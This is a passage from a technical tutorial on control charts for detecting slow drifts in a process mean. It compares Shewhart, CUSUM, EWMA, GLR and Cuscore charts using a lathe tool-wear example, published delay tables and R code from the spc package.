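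An in-control period before the drift helps a chart that uses a running average as its reference. *On Monitoring High-Dimensional Processes with Individual Observations* (2021) uses the term "learning time" for this period. If a chart with an allowance of 0.25σ has 50 in-control readings before a drift of β = 0.001 begins, the deviation from a fixed, correct reference exceeds the allowance 250 readings into the drift, while the deviation from a running average takes about 455. If the change levels off, the running average keeps approaching the new level and the deviation shrinks.

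Does and colleagues warn of this contamination and describe a remedy by G. Capizzi and G. Masarotto, who delay the updating to keep the newest readings out of the estimates. This works well for changes that the chart detects within the delay. In the example, however, a delay of 50 readings only reduces the wait from 455 readings to about 405. Slow drifts would need a delay of hundreds of readings, and a fixed baseline that the analyst has checked is usually better.

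### Choosing γ from costs

Once the inspector has a baseline, she can choose γ by comparing what false alarms and late detection cost. She needs four quantities:

- the cost of a false alarm, F
- the cost of an hour of undetected drift, c
- the average time before a drift begins, T
- the detection delay for each candidate γ, D

If the chart restarts after each false alarm, she can expect about T/γ of them before the drift begins, and the total cost is approximately

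F × T/γ + c × D

Suppose stopping the lathe to inspect the edge costs €100, and undetected wear costs €10 an hour in regrinding shafts. Earlier edges lasted 2,000 hours on average before they began to wear at β = 0.01. The delays below come from the rough correction for practical values of γ.

| γ (hours) | False alarms (€) | Delay (hours) | Late detection (€) | Total per edge (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
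| 100 | 2,000 | 39 | 390 | 2,390 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 56 | 560 | 760 |
| 3,000 | 67 | 62 | 620 | 687 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 67 | 670 | 690 |
| 30,000 | 7 | 71 | 710 | 717 |

The total cost is lowest when γ is between 3,000 and 10,000 hours, and it changes little over that range. Setting γ to 30,000 hours adds only about 4%, while setting it to 100 hours makes the total more than three times as high. Under a drift, setting γ too high is therefore much cheaper than setting it too low. The hourly cost of wear grows as the mean drifts further, which favours a smaller γ. But false alarms can also do harm beyond the time spent on them, because people who see too many may start to ignore the chart, as Does and colleagues point out. This favours a larger γ.

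The inspector chooses γ = 3,000 and a CUSUM with an allowance of 0.25σ. Siegmund's approximation gives a threshold of 10.7σ. Knoth's software package spc can also calculate the threshold for a chosen γ. If the noise is not normal, she can simulate in-control readings, record how long the chart runs before each alarm, and adjust the threshold until the average run length is 3,000.

She still has to allow for error in the baseline estimate. With 400 readings, the standard error of the level is 0.05σ, and in one baseline out of ten the estimate will be at least 0.064σ too low. A threshold of 10.7σ would then give a false-alarm interval of about 1,100 or less. Raising the threshold to 13.3σ restores the interval to 3,000 even when the estimate is 0.064σ too low, but delays detection by roughly six hours. This calculation assumes σ is known, whereas Gandy and Kvaløy's procedure allows for errors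 in the estimates of both the level and σ.

### When the average is the wrong target

The time to a false alarm is roughly exponential, so the probability of at least one within T hours is approximately 1 − e^(−T/γ), where γ is the average interval between false alarms. With γ = 3,000 hours, about 49% of edges will have at least one false alarm within 2,000 hours.

The average is even more misleading when the level is uncertain. Suppose that, for the chart designed for a step of 0.5σ, half of all baselines put the level 0.14σ too low and half 0.14σ too high. The false-alarm intervals are then 220 and 6,700. Their average is about 3,500, more than three times the intended 1,000, yet half the analysts get a false alarm every 220 observations. Lowering the threshold to bring the average back to 1,000 would give those analysts even more frequent false alarms. Gandy and Kvaløy found the same problem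 with adjustments based on the average. In *Controlling the EWMA $S^2$ control chart false alarm behavior* (2021), the run lengths of charts for the variance had heavy tails when the baseline contained fewer than about 50 samples, which made the average a misleading target there too.

Limiting the probability of a false alarm over a fixed period avoids this problem, because a run ten times as long as the period counts the same as one that just outlasts it. To keep that probability below α over T observations, the analyst sets γ to about T/(−ln(1 − α)). Gandy and Kvaløy's adjustment also works with this target.

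Which target is better depends on how false alarms do harm. If the chart runs indefinitely and each false alarm does the same modest harm, the total grows in proportion to 1/γ, so the average is the better target. A probability limit makes more sense when monitoring has an end date, or when a single false alarm would do lasting damage, for example by discrediting the whole scheme. It is also easier to interpret when observations are infrequent. For a monthly series, a γ of 1,000 is 83 years, which is of little help to someone who plans to monitor for ten. The equivalent chance of a false alarm in those ten years is about 11%.

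Suppose one false alarm would make the lathe's operators stop trusting the chart, and the inspector wants at most a 10% chance of one during the 2,000 hours before wear usually begins. She then needs a γ of about 19,000 instead of 3,000. This raises the predicted delay from 62 hours to 70 and, by the cost formula, adds only about €20 per edge.

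## Shewhart, CUSUM and EWMA charts on a drifting series

The inspector has a baseline, a false-alarm interval and an allowance of 0.25σ, but she has not compared her CUSUM with the alternatives. Most published comparisons would not help her because they cover step changes. Bissell (1984), in *The Performance of Control Charts and Cusums Under Linear Trend*, calculated the average delays of some well-known charts under a linear drift, and several later authors did the same for other charts.

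### The three rules

All three charts start from the standardised reading x, which is the measurement minus the in-control level, divided by σ.

A Shewhart chart alarms when x falls outside ±L. Its only design step is to choose L so that an in-control reading falls outside these limits with probability 1/γ. For γ = 465, L is 3.069.

A CUSUM chart for an upward change keeps a running sum S, which starts at zero:

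Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − k)

It alarms when S exceeds the threshold h. A second sum, with the sign of x reversed, watches for downward changes. The design takes two steps:

1. Choose the shift δ that the chart should detect fastest, and set the allowance k to δ/2.
2. Choose h to give the intended false-alarm interval. For one sum, Siegmund's approximation is γ ≈ (e²ᵏᵇ − 2kb − 1)/(2k²), where b = h + 1.166. Running both sums halves the interval.

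With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the formula gives an interval of 469 for the two sums together. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the exact value as 465.

An EWMA chart keeps a weighted average z, which also starts at zero:

zᵢ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)zᵢ₋₁

A reading j observations old has weight λ(1 − λ)ʲ. The squares of these weights add up to λ/(2 − λ), so the noise in z has standard deviation √(λ/(2 − λ)), in units of σ. The chart alarms when z falls outside ±L√(λ/(2 − λ)). The analyst chooses λ, then finds the L that gives the intended γ, usually with software.

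For the first few readings z is less noisy than this, because it starts at zero. Montana State University's course notes, *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*, recommend narrower limits during that period. The narrower limits help to catch a process that starts off target, but they help little with a slow drift, which has barely moved the mean by the time the limits have widened.

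### One series on all three charts

Suppose the lathe is cutting an unusually hard steel, and the edge begins to wear at reading 5 with β = 0.2. This is 20 times faster than the earlier wear, which keeps the example short. The readings below are invented and are in units of σ. The CUSUM has k = 0.5 and h = 5, and the EWMA has λ = 0.2 and L = 2.938, which puts its limit at 0.98. All three charts have a false-alarm interval of 465 when used in both directions, but the table shows only the upward CUSUM.

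| Reading | True mean | x (limit 3.07) | CUSUM (threshold 5) | EWMA (limit 0.98) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.9 | 0 | −0.13 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.03 |
| 5 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.08 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.23 |
| 7 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.29 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.59 |
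| 11 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.79 |
| 12 | 1.6 | 2.9 | **5.6** | **1.21** |
| 13 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 6.5 | 1.25 |
| 14 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 8.6 | 1.52 |
| 15 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 9.3 | 1.46 |
| 16 | 2.4 | **3.2** | 12.0 | 1.81 |

At reading 12, the CUSUM is 3.2 + 2.9 − 0.5 = 5.6 and the EWMA is 0.2 × 2.9 + 0.8 × 0.79 = 1.21, so both charts alarm. The Shewhart chart alarms four readings later, when the true mean has risen from 1.6σ to 2.4σ. CUSUM and EWMA charts often alarm at the same reading. In Montana State University's worked example, which uses different settings, both alarm at the last of 16 readings.

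The alarm also gives rough estimates of the current mean and of when the change began. The textbook chapter's estimate of the current mean is k + S/N, where N is the number of consecutive readings for which S has been above zero. Here N is 5, and the estimate is 0.5 + 5.6/5 = 1.62σ, almost exactly the true 1.6σ. The match is this close by luck, because the formula averages readings 8 to 12, over which the true mean averaged only 1.2σ, and the noise in those readings happened to make up the difference. A common estimate of when a change began is the last reading at which S was zero, which here puts the start of the wear after reading 7, three readings too late. Under a slower drift this error can be much larger, because S keeps returning to zero while the mean is still below k.

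The EWMA underestimates a rising mean. The weighted average age of its data is (1 − λ)/λ readings, so once a drift has lasted a while, z lags behind the mean by β(1 − λ)/λ. For λ = 0.2 and β = 0.2, the lag is 0.8σ. The textbook chapter and the course notes both present z as a forecast of the mean at the next reading. That forecast is reasonable after a step but too low during a drift.

Users of CUSUM sometimes start S at h/2 instead of zero, to catch a fault that is already present when monitoring begins. The textbook chapter reports a calculation by J. M. Lucas and R. B. Crosier in which this head start cut the delay after a 1σ step from 10.4 readings to 6.35 and reduced γ only from 465 to 430. It does little for a slow drift, because with k = 0.5 a head start of 2.5 disappears in about five in-control readings, long before the mean has moved noticeably.

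### Why a long memory suits a slow drift

Ignoring the noise makes the effect of k and h easy to see. Under a drift, S stays at zero until the mean reaches k, which takes k/β readings. After that, the excess over k grows by β with every reading, so S reaches h after a further √(2h/β) readings:

delay ≈ k/β + √(2h/β)

When β is small, the first term dominates and a small k is better. When β is large, the second term dominates and a small h is better. But lowering k means raising h to keep false alarms equally rare, so no single pair of k and h is best for all drift rates.

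Zou, Liu and Wang calculated the actual delays, with noise included, for three CUSUM charts and three EWMA charts. Each chart is one-sided and has a false-alarm interval of about 1,730. Knoth gives the CUSUM results on the manual page that supplied the delays used earlier, and the EWMA results in *Compute ARLs of EWMA control charts under drift*.

| β | CUSUM, k = 0.25 | k = 0.5 | k = 0.75 | EWMA, λ = 0.035 | λ = 0.111 | λ = 0.231 |
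|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 231 | 275 | 317 | 215 | 253 | 297 |
| 0.01 | 56.9 | 61.8 | 69.3 | 55.6 | 58.8 | 66.1 |
| 0.1 | 15.4 | 14.7 | 14.2 | 15.5 | 13.9 | 13.8 |
| 1 | 4.63 | 3.80 | 3.45 | 4.67 | 3.83 | 3.43 |

The thresholds of the three CUSUM charts are 9.66, 5.62 and 3.904. For β = 1, the formula without noise predicts detection delays of 4.6, 3.9 and 3.5 readings, which are very close to the actual delays. For β = 0.01, it predicts 69, 84 and 103 readings, which are too long, but it ranks the charts correctly.

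At every drift rate in this table, and at the others that Zou, Liu and Wang tried, the best of the three allowances is the one closest to half the mean's level at the alarm. At β = 0.01, for example, the mean has reached about 0.57σ, half of that is 0.28σ, and k = 0.25 is the fastest. This is the usual rule k = δ/2, with the level at the alarm in place of the step size. No theorem guarantees it, but the inspector can use it to choose an allowance. For her γ of 3,000 and β of 0.01, the predicted delay was 62 hours, by which time the mean has moved 0.62σ. Half of that is 0.31σ, so her allowance of 0.25σ is about right.

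The weight λ involves a similar compromise. Averaging over a longer stretch reduces the noise in z, so the limit can sit closer to the baseline, but the average then lags further behind the mean. Without noise, a drift that has lasted several times 1/λ readings triggers an alarm after about

delay ≈ limit/β + (1 − λ)/λ

F. F. Gan's three EWMA charts from 1991, which Knoth also reproduces, have weights of 0.676, 0.242 and 0.047 and limits of 2.204σ, 1.111σ and 0.403σ. If the mean rises by 0.01σ per reading (β = 0.01), it takes 220 readings to reach the first limit but only 40 to reach the third, and the third chart's lag of 20 readings is small compared with that difference. If the mean rises by 1σ per reading, the third chart's long averaging delays detection.

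After a step, the best EWMA takes 23% longer than CUSUM to signal, according to theoretical work cited in *A Numerical Approach to Performance Analysis of Quickest Change-Point Detection Procedures* (Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2009). In Zou, Liu and Wang's results, however, EWMA is slightly faster under the slow drifts in the table. Part of the reason may be that their calculations start the drift at the first reading, when S is at zero, its worst possible position, and z is in the middle of its range. In practice z may be low when a drift begins, and a small λ makes it slow to recover. But with λ = 0.035 and β = 0.01, starting two of its own standard deviations too low delays z by only about four readings, by a calculation that ignores noise. For slow drifts, the choice of k or λ matters more than the choice between the two charts.

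### Published delays for EWMA and Shewhart

Gan's EWMA charts watch both directions with γ = 500.

| β | λ = 0.676 | λ = 0.242 | λ = 0.047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 482 | 460 | 424 |
| 0.001 | 289 | 231 | 185 |
| 0.01 | 81.7 | 61.3 | 52.7 |
| 0.1 | 17.0 | 14.2 | 15.3 |
| 1 | 4.09 | 4.28 | 5.25 |

The long memory brings the alarm forward by 104 readings at β = 0.001 and delays it by about one reading at β = 1, where the order of the three charts reverses. An analyst who measures delay in readings should therefore lean towards a small λ when the drift rate is uncertain. The argument is weaker if the harm depends on how far the mean has moved, because the long memory lowers the average level at the alarm from 0.29σ to 0.19σ at β = 0.001 but raises it by more than σ at β = 1.

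None of these charts is much use against the slowest drift in the table, β = 0.0001, where even the best brings the average alarm forward by only 15%. At β = 0.001, the best chart's delay of 185 readings is well below 500, but almost a third of charts on an in-control series would also have alarmed by then.

Aerne, Champ and Rigdon, in *Evaluation of control charts under linear trend* (1991), compared EWMA with Shewhart charts, again using two-sided charts but with γ = 465. They also supplemented the Shewhart chart with run rules, which signal unusual patterns among recent readings. The four-of-five rule, for instance, normally signals when four of the last five readings are on the same side of the baseline and more than 1σ from it. The figures come from the EWMA page and a companion page, Knoth's *Compute ARLs of Shewhart control charts with and without runs rules*.

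| β | Shewhart alone | With two-of-three rule | With four-of-five rule | With ten-on-one-side rule | EWMA, λ = 0.133 | EWMA, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0056 | 137 | 121 | 105 | 107 | 77 | 103 |
| 0.01 | 96 | 84 | 73 | 75 | 54 | 71 |
| 0.1 | 19.1 | 16.8 | 15.5 | 17.3 | 13.1 | 14.6 |
| 1 | 3.35 | 3.22 | 3.63 | 3.52 | 3.58 | 3.07 |

At β = 0.0056, the mean has reached 0.77σ when the Shewhart chart alarms, 0.59σ with the four-of-five rule and 0.43σ with the longer-memory EWMA. At β = 1, the Shewhart chart alarms slightly sooner than that EWMA.

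The Shewhart chart compares better with CUSUM and EWMA charts under a slow drift than after a small step. In the textbook chapter, it takes four times as long as a CUSUM to detect a step of 0.5σ, with an average delay of 155 readings compared with 38, even though the CUSUM also has somewhat fewer false alarms. Under the slowest drift in Aerne, Champ and Rigdon's comparison, the Shewhart chart takes only 1.8 times as long as the better EWMA. The gap is smaller because a drifting mean, unlike one that has shifted by a small step, eventually moves far enough for single readings to cross the limit.

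According to the textbook chapter, analysts often run a Shewhart chart to catch large shifts alongside a CUSUM to catch small ones. The same combination can detect both fast and slow drifts. The combined false alarm rate is nearly the sum of the two charts' rates, so each chart needs a wider limit than it would have alone.

### Why the tables cannot be compared with each other

Four of the published charts have almost the same delay at β = 0.01. Gan's EWMA with λ = 0.047 takes 52.7 readings to signal, the EWMA of Aerne, Champ and Rigdon with λ = 0.133 takes 54.2, and that of Zou, Liu and Wang with λ = 0.035 takes 55.6. The CUSUM that Gan studied in 1992, with k = 0.25 and h = 8, takes 52.0 and looks best on delay alone.

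The false-alarm rates reverse that ranking. A two-sided chart raises about half of its false alarms on each side, so it raises a false upward alarm about once every 1,000 readings with γ = 500 and about once every 930 with γ = 465. Gan's CUSUM, which is upward-only, raises one about every 740 readings. The chart of Zou, Liu and Wang, also upward-only, raises one every 1,730. Their chart takes less than four readings longer to signal than Gan's CUSUM and raises fewer than half as many false upward alarms.

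The tables also count readings differently. Knoth's settings for reproducing Gan's values start with one reading at the old level, while those for the other two papers start with the first drifted reading. This one-reading difference is negligible when β is 0.001 but accounts for about a quarter of the delay when β is 1.

### Run rules, and the rule for rising points

Run rules let a Shewhart chart use several recent readings instead of only the latest one. In the example series, readings 8, 9, 11 and 12 are all above 1σ, so the four-of-five rule would have signalled at reading 12, the same reading as CUSUM and EWMA.

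In the comparison by Aerne, Champ and Rigdon, charts with run rules have wider limits to keep γ at 465. The limits are 14% wider with the four-of-five rule. Analysts who add rules to an ordinary chart seldom make this adjustment. According to Analyse-it's *Shewhart control chart rules*, a software manual, adding the two-of-three rule, the four-of-five rule and a rule for eight readings on one side reduces the false-alarm interval from 370 to about 92. Much of the faster detection then comes from more frequent alarms. *Extending zone rules to detect process drift* describes a search through 613 such rules, using simulated drifts of between 0.0003σ and 0.03σ per reading. After a discount for false alarms, only 13 made the chart more than 10% more sensitive, and these were mostly the longer rules.

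Run rules do not apply to EWMA charts. According to Montana State University, successive values of z share most of their data and are strongly correlated, so it is not unusual for several in a row to fall on one side of the baseline.

One popular rule signals when six consecutive readings rise steadily or fall steadily. SAS's *Interpreting Standard Tests for Special Causes* cites L. S. Nelson, who wrote in 1985 that this pattern signals a drift in the mean and gave tool wear as a possible cause. *The Ambiguous Control Chart Trend Rule* (Arthur, 2021) notes that the original Western Electric rules, an early and influential set, did not include it, and that users disagree about whether it needs six points or seven. Davis and Woodall (1988) examined it in *Performance of the Control Chart Trend Rule Under Linear Shift*. A short calculation explains why the rule hardly helps to detect drifts.

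When nothing has changed, every ordering of six readings is equally likely, so the chance that they are in rising order is 1/720. Because overlapping runs come in clusters, the average wait for the first run of six rising readings is longer than 720 readings, at about 840. For a run of seven, the average wait is about 5,760 readings, so choosing between six and seven, the disagreement Arthur describes, changes the false-alarm interval almost sevenfold.

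The drift barely changes these figures. The rule compares each reading with the one before, and under a drift successive readings differ by only β on average, while the noise in that difference has a standard deviation of 1.4σ. At β = 0.01, the average wait falls from about 840 readings to about 780. Because the rule ignores the level, runs of rising readings are no more frequent after the mean has risen by 3σ than when the drift begins. Even at β = 0.1, the rule alone would take around 400 readings to signal, by which time the mean would be 40σ too high. In the example series, the mean rises by 0.2σ at every reading from the fifth onwards, yet the longest run of rising readings is three.

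The rule adds false alarms. Runs of six in either direction occur about once in 420 in-control readings, so adding the rule to a chart with 3σ limits shortens the average interval between false alarms from 370 readings to roughly 200. In the 96 readings that the Shewhart chart of Aerne, Champ and Rigdon needs at β = 0.01, the chance of six rising readings in a row is about 11%, compared with about 10% without any drift.

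### Checking a design

An analyst can calculate a Shewhart chart's average delay by hand. It equals 1, plus the chance of no alarm after one reading, plus the chance of no alarm after two, and so on. With β = 1 and limits of ±3.069, the first five drifting readings trigger an alarm with probabilities of 0.019, 0.143, 0.473, 0.824 and 0.973. The chances of no alarm after one to five readings are therefore 0.981, 0.841, 0.444, 0.078 and 0.002. The total is 3.35, which matches the value published by Aerne, Champ and Rigdon.

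CUSUM and EWMA need more work because the chance of an alarm at the next reading depends on the current value of S or z. Gan's method works backwards in time:

1. Pick a late reading, number m, and assume that the mean stops rising there. From then on the chart faces a constant shift of mβ. Calculate the average remaining time to an alarm for every possible current value of the chart, using the standard equations for a step.
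2. Move back one reading. The average remaining time is now 1 plus the average of the times from step 1 over everything the reading might be, with zero for readings that trigger an alarm.
3. Repeat step 2 until the start of the drift, and take the result for the value at which the chart starts.
4. Increase m until the answer stops changing.

A computer cannot store an answer for every possible value of the chart, so it uses a few dozen well-chosen values and interpolates. Knoth (2025), in *spc*, provides the method in a free package for the statistical language R. These lines check one of the CUSUM charts and one of the EWMA charts of Zou, Liu and Wang:

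```
library(spc)
xcusum.arl(k = 0.25, h = 9.66, mu = 0)
xDcusum.arl(k = 0.25, h = 9.66, delta = 0.01)
xDewma.arl(l = 0.03479, c = 2.711, delta = 0.01, zr = -6, r = 50)
```

The first result should be close to 1,730, the false-alarm interval. The other two should be close to 56.9 and 55.6, the delays at β = 0.01. To test her own design, the inspector would replace 9.66 with her threshold of 10.7, or with 13.3 if she allows for error in the baseline. The package assumes independent, normally distributed readings and does not calculate delays under drift for a two-sided CUSUM.

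Such checks are worthwhile even for published figures. In 2006, H. M. Fahmy and E. A. Elsayed simulated an EWMA with λ = 0.1 and a drift that began at reading 51. They reported an average delay of 12.97 readings at β = 0.1, with a standard error of 0.03. Knoth repeated the simulation with 100 million runs and found 12.78 for that start and 12.99 for a drift that begins at the first reading. The published value matches the second case, not the one the paper describes. An error of 0.2 readings hardly matters here, but it shows that the starting point of a drift is easy to get wrong.

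### How a badly tuned chart shows itself

When k is too large for the drift, S keeps falling back to zero although the readings are high on average. If the mean has settled 0.3σ above the baseline and k is 0.5, S tends to fall by 0.2 per reading, and only noise can trigger an alarm. The average of the last 100 readings has a standard error of 0.1σ, so it would show the shift clearly while the CUSUM showed almost nothing. Similarly, an EWMA with too large a λ is nearly as jagged as the data and stays mostly above the baseline without reaching the limit.

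When k or λ is too small, the chart alarms only after the change is obvious in the raw data. If several readings are beyond 3σ before the CUSUM alarms, k is too small for drifts that fast. If λ is too small, the readings run far ahead of the EWMA line. The inspector can also compare the estimated level at a genuine alarm with 2k, the step she designed the chart to detect. In Zou, Liu and Wang's results, the chart with k = 0.75 alarms at an average level of 0.69σ when β is 0.01, less than half of its design step of 1.5σ. The chart with k = 0.25 alarms at 4.6σ when β is 1, about nine times its design step.

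Counting false alarms can reveal a wrong σ or threshold. If the mean time between false alarms, γ, is 3,000 readings, four or more alarms in 3,000 in-control readings occur only about 2% of the time, and 9,000 readings pass without an alarm about 5% of the time. Few baselines are long enough for such a count, but σ is easy to check directly. About 32% of normally distributed in-control readings should lie more than 1σ from the baseline level, which is about 127 out of 400. If the inspector has overestimated σ by 20%, she will find only about 92.

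She can also test the whole chart before the edge wears, by adding a drift to stored baseline readings. She adds 0.01σ to the first reading, 0.02σ to the second and so on, records when the chart alarms, and repeats this from different starting points. If the delays are much longer than those calculated with spc, she has probably overestimated σ. If they are much shorter, and the chart also alarms often on the unaltered readings, she may have underestimated σ, or successive readings may be correlated.

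## Charts designed for gradual change

A CUSUM's allowance and an EWMA's weight each suit a particular range of drift rates, but the analyst often does not know the rate in advance. A generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) chart estimates it from the data. It finds the best-fitting change over all possible start times and sizes, then compares how well that change and no change fit the data.

### Fitting a drift from every possible start

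Suppose a drift began n readings ago, so that the last n readings x₁ to xₙ have means β, 2β, …, nβ above the known in-control level, in units of σ. The GLR chart for a linear drift then works as follows:

1. A reading x whose mean has moved by μ adds μx − μ²/2 to the evidence for a change. Over the n readings this comes to βA − β²B/2, where A = 1·x₁ + 2·x₂ + … + n·xₙ and B = 1² + 2² + … + n².
2. The slope that makes this total largest is A/B, which is the least-squares slope of a line starting from the known level.
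3. With that slope, the evidence is A²/(2B).
4. Repeat the calculation for every possible start, take the largest result and raise an alarm if it exceeds a limit. A chart for upward drifts ignores starts for which A is negative.

The series from the hard steel shows how this works. The wear began at reading 5 with β = 0.2, and the CUSUM and EWMA charts both alarmed at reading 12. At that reading, the calculation gives:

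| Assumed first drifted reading | A | B | Slope A/B | Evidence A²/(2B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.1 | 285 | 0.21 | 6.55 |
| 5 | 52.6 | 204 | 0.26 | 6.78 |
| **6** | **43.9** | **140** | **0.31** | **6.88** |
| 7 | 34.9 | 91 | 0.38 | 6.69 |
| 8 | 27.4 | 55 | 0.50 | 6.83 |
| 9 | 19.3 | 30 | 0.64 | 6.21 |
| 12 | 2.9 | 1 | 2.90 | 4.21 |

The chart's estimated start is reading 6, one reading too late, and its estimated slope is 0.31, about 50% too high. Four readings later, the best fit has the correct start, reading 5, and a nearly correct slope of 0.22. The inspector should not trust the start date estimated at the first alarm, because at reading 12 every start from reading 1 to reading 9 has a likelihood within a factor of three of the best one.

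The control limit is the only thing an analyst has to set on a generalized likelihood ratio chart. *A Generalized Likelihood Ratio Control Chart for Monitoring the Process Mean* (Xu, Wang and Reynolds, 2013) gives an equation that approximates the limit for a chosen average time between false alarms. The analyst can also find the limit by simulating in-control readings.

### Why a step fits a drift almost as well

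A GLR chart for a step uses the same search but fits a constant level after each assumed start. If the last m readings add up to C, the evidence is C²/(2m). At reading 12 of the example, the best-fitting step is 1.6σ, starting at reading 8. Its evidence is 6.56, only slightly below the 6.88 for the drift.

This result extends beyond the example. After n readings of a drift, the last m shifts add up to about β(mn − m²/2), so a step fitted to those readings provides evidence of β²m(n − m/2)²/2. This reaches its maximum of 4β²n³/27 when m is two thirds of n. The drift's full evidence is β²n³/6, so the best step provides eight ninths of it. By the cube-root law, losing the other ninth lengthens the delay by only 4%.

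The step chart does much worse at dating the change, because the fitted step starts a third of the way into the drift. If an alarm comes 60 hours after the edge began to wear, the step chart will typically date the start of the wear about 20 hours late. Xu et al. found that, over a wide range of drift rates, the drift GLR detected changes faster on average than the step GLR and estimated the change point more accurately. By the calculation above, the more accurate date is more valuable than the faster detection.

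A chart designed for either a sustained shift or a linear drift assumes the shape of the change, which the analyst may not know. Choi and Lee (2014), in *GLR Charts for Simultaneously Monitoring a Sustained Shift and a Linear Drift*, combined the searches for both shapes in one chart. They report that, across a wide range of shift sizes and drift rates, it performed better overall than CUSUM charts, single-purpose GLR charts and combinations of charts.

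### Cuscore, generalized EWMA and adaptive EWMA

A cumulative score (Cuscore) chart also uses the shape of the drift, but the analyst must supply the slope β. The j-th reading since the last restart, x, adds r(x − r/2) to a running sum, where r = βj. When the sum would turn negative, it returns to zero and r returns to β. With a constant r, this is an ordinary CUSUM.

Restarts cause trouble when the drift is weak at first, because the chart may start its assumed ramp too late. With β set correctly to 0.2, the Cuscore for the hard steel last restarts at reading 7. At reading 12 its assumed mean is 1.0σ, while the true mean is 1.6σ. Its sum is 4.4, but would have been 6.4 if the ramp had started at the right time. Runger and Testik (2003), in *Control Charts for Monitoring Fault Signatures*, found that a Cuscore without restarts did very well if the fault began with monitoring and poorly if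 it began later. Restarts helped, but the GLR chart was still slightly faster.

The generalized EWMA of Han and Tsung (2004), in *A generalized EWMA control chart and its comparison*, doesn't require assuming the size of the step. It computes EWMAs with weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, divides each by its standard deviation and alarms when the largest exceeds a limit. Han and Tsung proved that, as γ goes to infinity, it detects a step of any size faster than the best single EWMA. It is also faster than a CUSUM designed for a step of δ, unless the true step is between 0.78δ and 1.38δ. At both ends of that interval, the two charts are equally fast. The large-γ formulas make the CUSUM 8% slower than the GLR there, so the generalized EWMA must be about 8% slower than the GLR too.

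An adaptive EWMA changes its weight according to the latest reading. If the reading is close to the current average, the average moves by the usual fraction λ of the difference. If it is far away, the average moves most of the way towards it. Su, Shu and Tsui (2011), in *Adaptive EWMA procedures for monitoring processes subject to linear drifts*, calculated the delays of such charts under drift, and the adaptive version did better in their comparisons. Under a slow drift, however, the weight seldom changes, because the average stays close to the mean and few readings fall far from it. With λ = 0.035 and β = 0.01, for example, the lag is 0.28σ. The adaptive chart then behaves almost like an ordinary EWMA, and its advantage is in detecting faster drifts.

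### How much the extra work gains

Zou and colleagues compared CUSUM, EWMA, generalized EWMA and both GLR charts under linear drift. For very large γ, the drift GLR performed best overall, although a chart can be the best choice across all drift rates without being the fastest at any one of them. Based on simulations with practical values of γ, they recommended both the drift GLR and the generalized EWMA for balanced protection against drifts of different sizes.

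Han and Tsung (2005), in *Comparison of the Cuscore, GLRT and CUSUM Control Charts*, show how large the difference can be. They studied changes that approach a steady level and proved that, as γ goes to infinity, only the final level matters. Between a CUSUM and a Cuscore, the chart whose own assumed final level is closer to the true one is faster, and the GLR beats both unless one of them has exactly the right level. They then simulated charts with γ of about 870, running each case 10,000 times. In one set of cases the mean jumps and then rises by a further quarter over the next few readings:

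| True change | Cuscore for a fall from 1σ to 0.25σ | CUSUM for 1σ | Cuscore for a rise from 1σ to 1.25σ | GLR with the right shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25σ, rising to 0.31σ | 54.5 | 94.2 | 113 | 96.6 |
| 0.5σ, rising to 0.63σ | 21.5 | 24.0 | 27.8 | 29.7 |
| 1σ, rising to 1.25σ | 8.33 | 7.84 | 7.63 | 9.30 |
| 3σ, rising to 3.75σ | 1.69 | 2.39 | 2.21 | 1.95 |

Getting the final level right matters more for a Cuscore than getting the shape right. The Cuscore with the wrong shape but nearly the right final level detects the smallest change in half the time taken by the Cuscore with the right shape but a final level four times too high.

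The GLR is not the fastest chart in any row. Han and Tsung attribute this to γ not being large enough for their theorem to apply. The GLR takes longer because its limit is higher, at 6.75 on the scale of log evidence compared with 3.17 for the Cuscore in the first column. It needs a higher limit because it searches over changes of all sizes, including huge ones that rest on one or two readings, which gives noise many more ways to produce a false alarm. Evidence of a small change builds slowly, so it takes a long time to make up the difference between the limits.

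For the lathe, the inspector's CUSUM, with γ = 3,000 and an allowance of 0.25σ, has a limit of 5.35 on this scale. Judging from Han and Tsung's figure, a drift GLR with the same γ would again need a higher limit, about 8. If we ignore noise, the CUSUM alarms after 71 hours at β = 0.01 and the GLR after 78. At β = 0.1 both take 17 hours, and at β = 1 the CUSUM takes 5 and the GLR 4. Noise makes all these alarms earlier, and for drifts much slower than 0.01 its effect is too large for this calculation to be useful.

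A flexible chart also has little room to improve on the CUSUM. In the published delays for γ = 1,730, the CUSUM with an allowance of 0.25σ was within 12% of the fastest chart at drift rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and only about one reading behind at β = 1. An inspector who knows roughly how fast edges wear would therefore detect the wear little or no sooner with a GLR chart. If she wants the GLR estimates of the drift's start and slope, she can keep running her CUSUM and make the GLR calculation once, when the CUSUM alarms.

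Two studies of changes other than drifts also found simpler charts competitive. *Sequential Detection of Transient Signals in High Dimensional Data Stream* (2022) compared charts on temporary shifts lasting 20 to 50 readings, with 50,000 simulated runs each. An EWMA with λ = 0.05 detected about as many shifts as a GLR chart and was easier to calculate. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Simultaneous Monitoring of Mean and Variance* (2025) reports that, for changes in the mean alone, an adaptive CUSUM performed about as well as a GLR chart with less computation and tuning, though the GLR chart was slightly better for large shifts.

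### Limiting the search to a window

The full GLR search gets longer with every reading, because each one adds another possible start. After 10,000 hours, the lathe's chart has 10,000 starts to check. A computer can do this easily for one lathe, but the computing load becomes serious with thousands of series or thousands of readings a second. A window-limited GLR chart checks only starts within the last w readings, so the work per reading stops growing. Liang and colleagues proved that such a chart still reaches the limit on detection speed for changes that keep growing, even when the analyst does not know the growth rate, provided the window grows suitably with γ.

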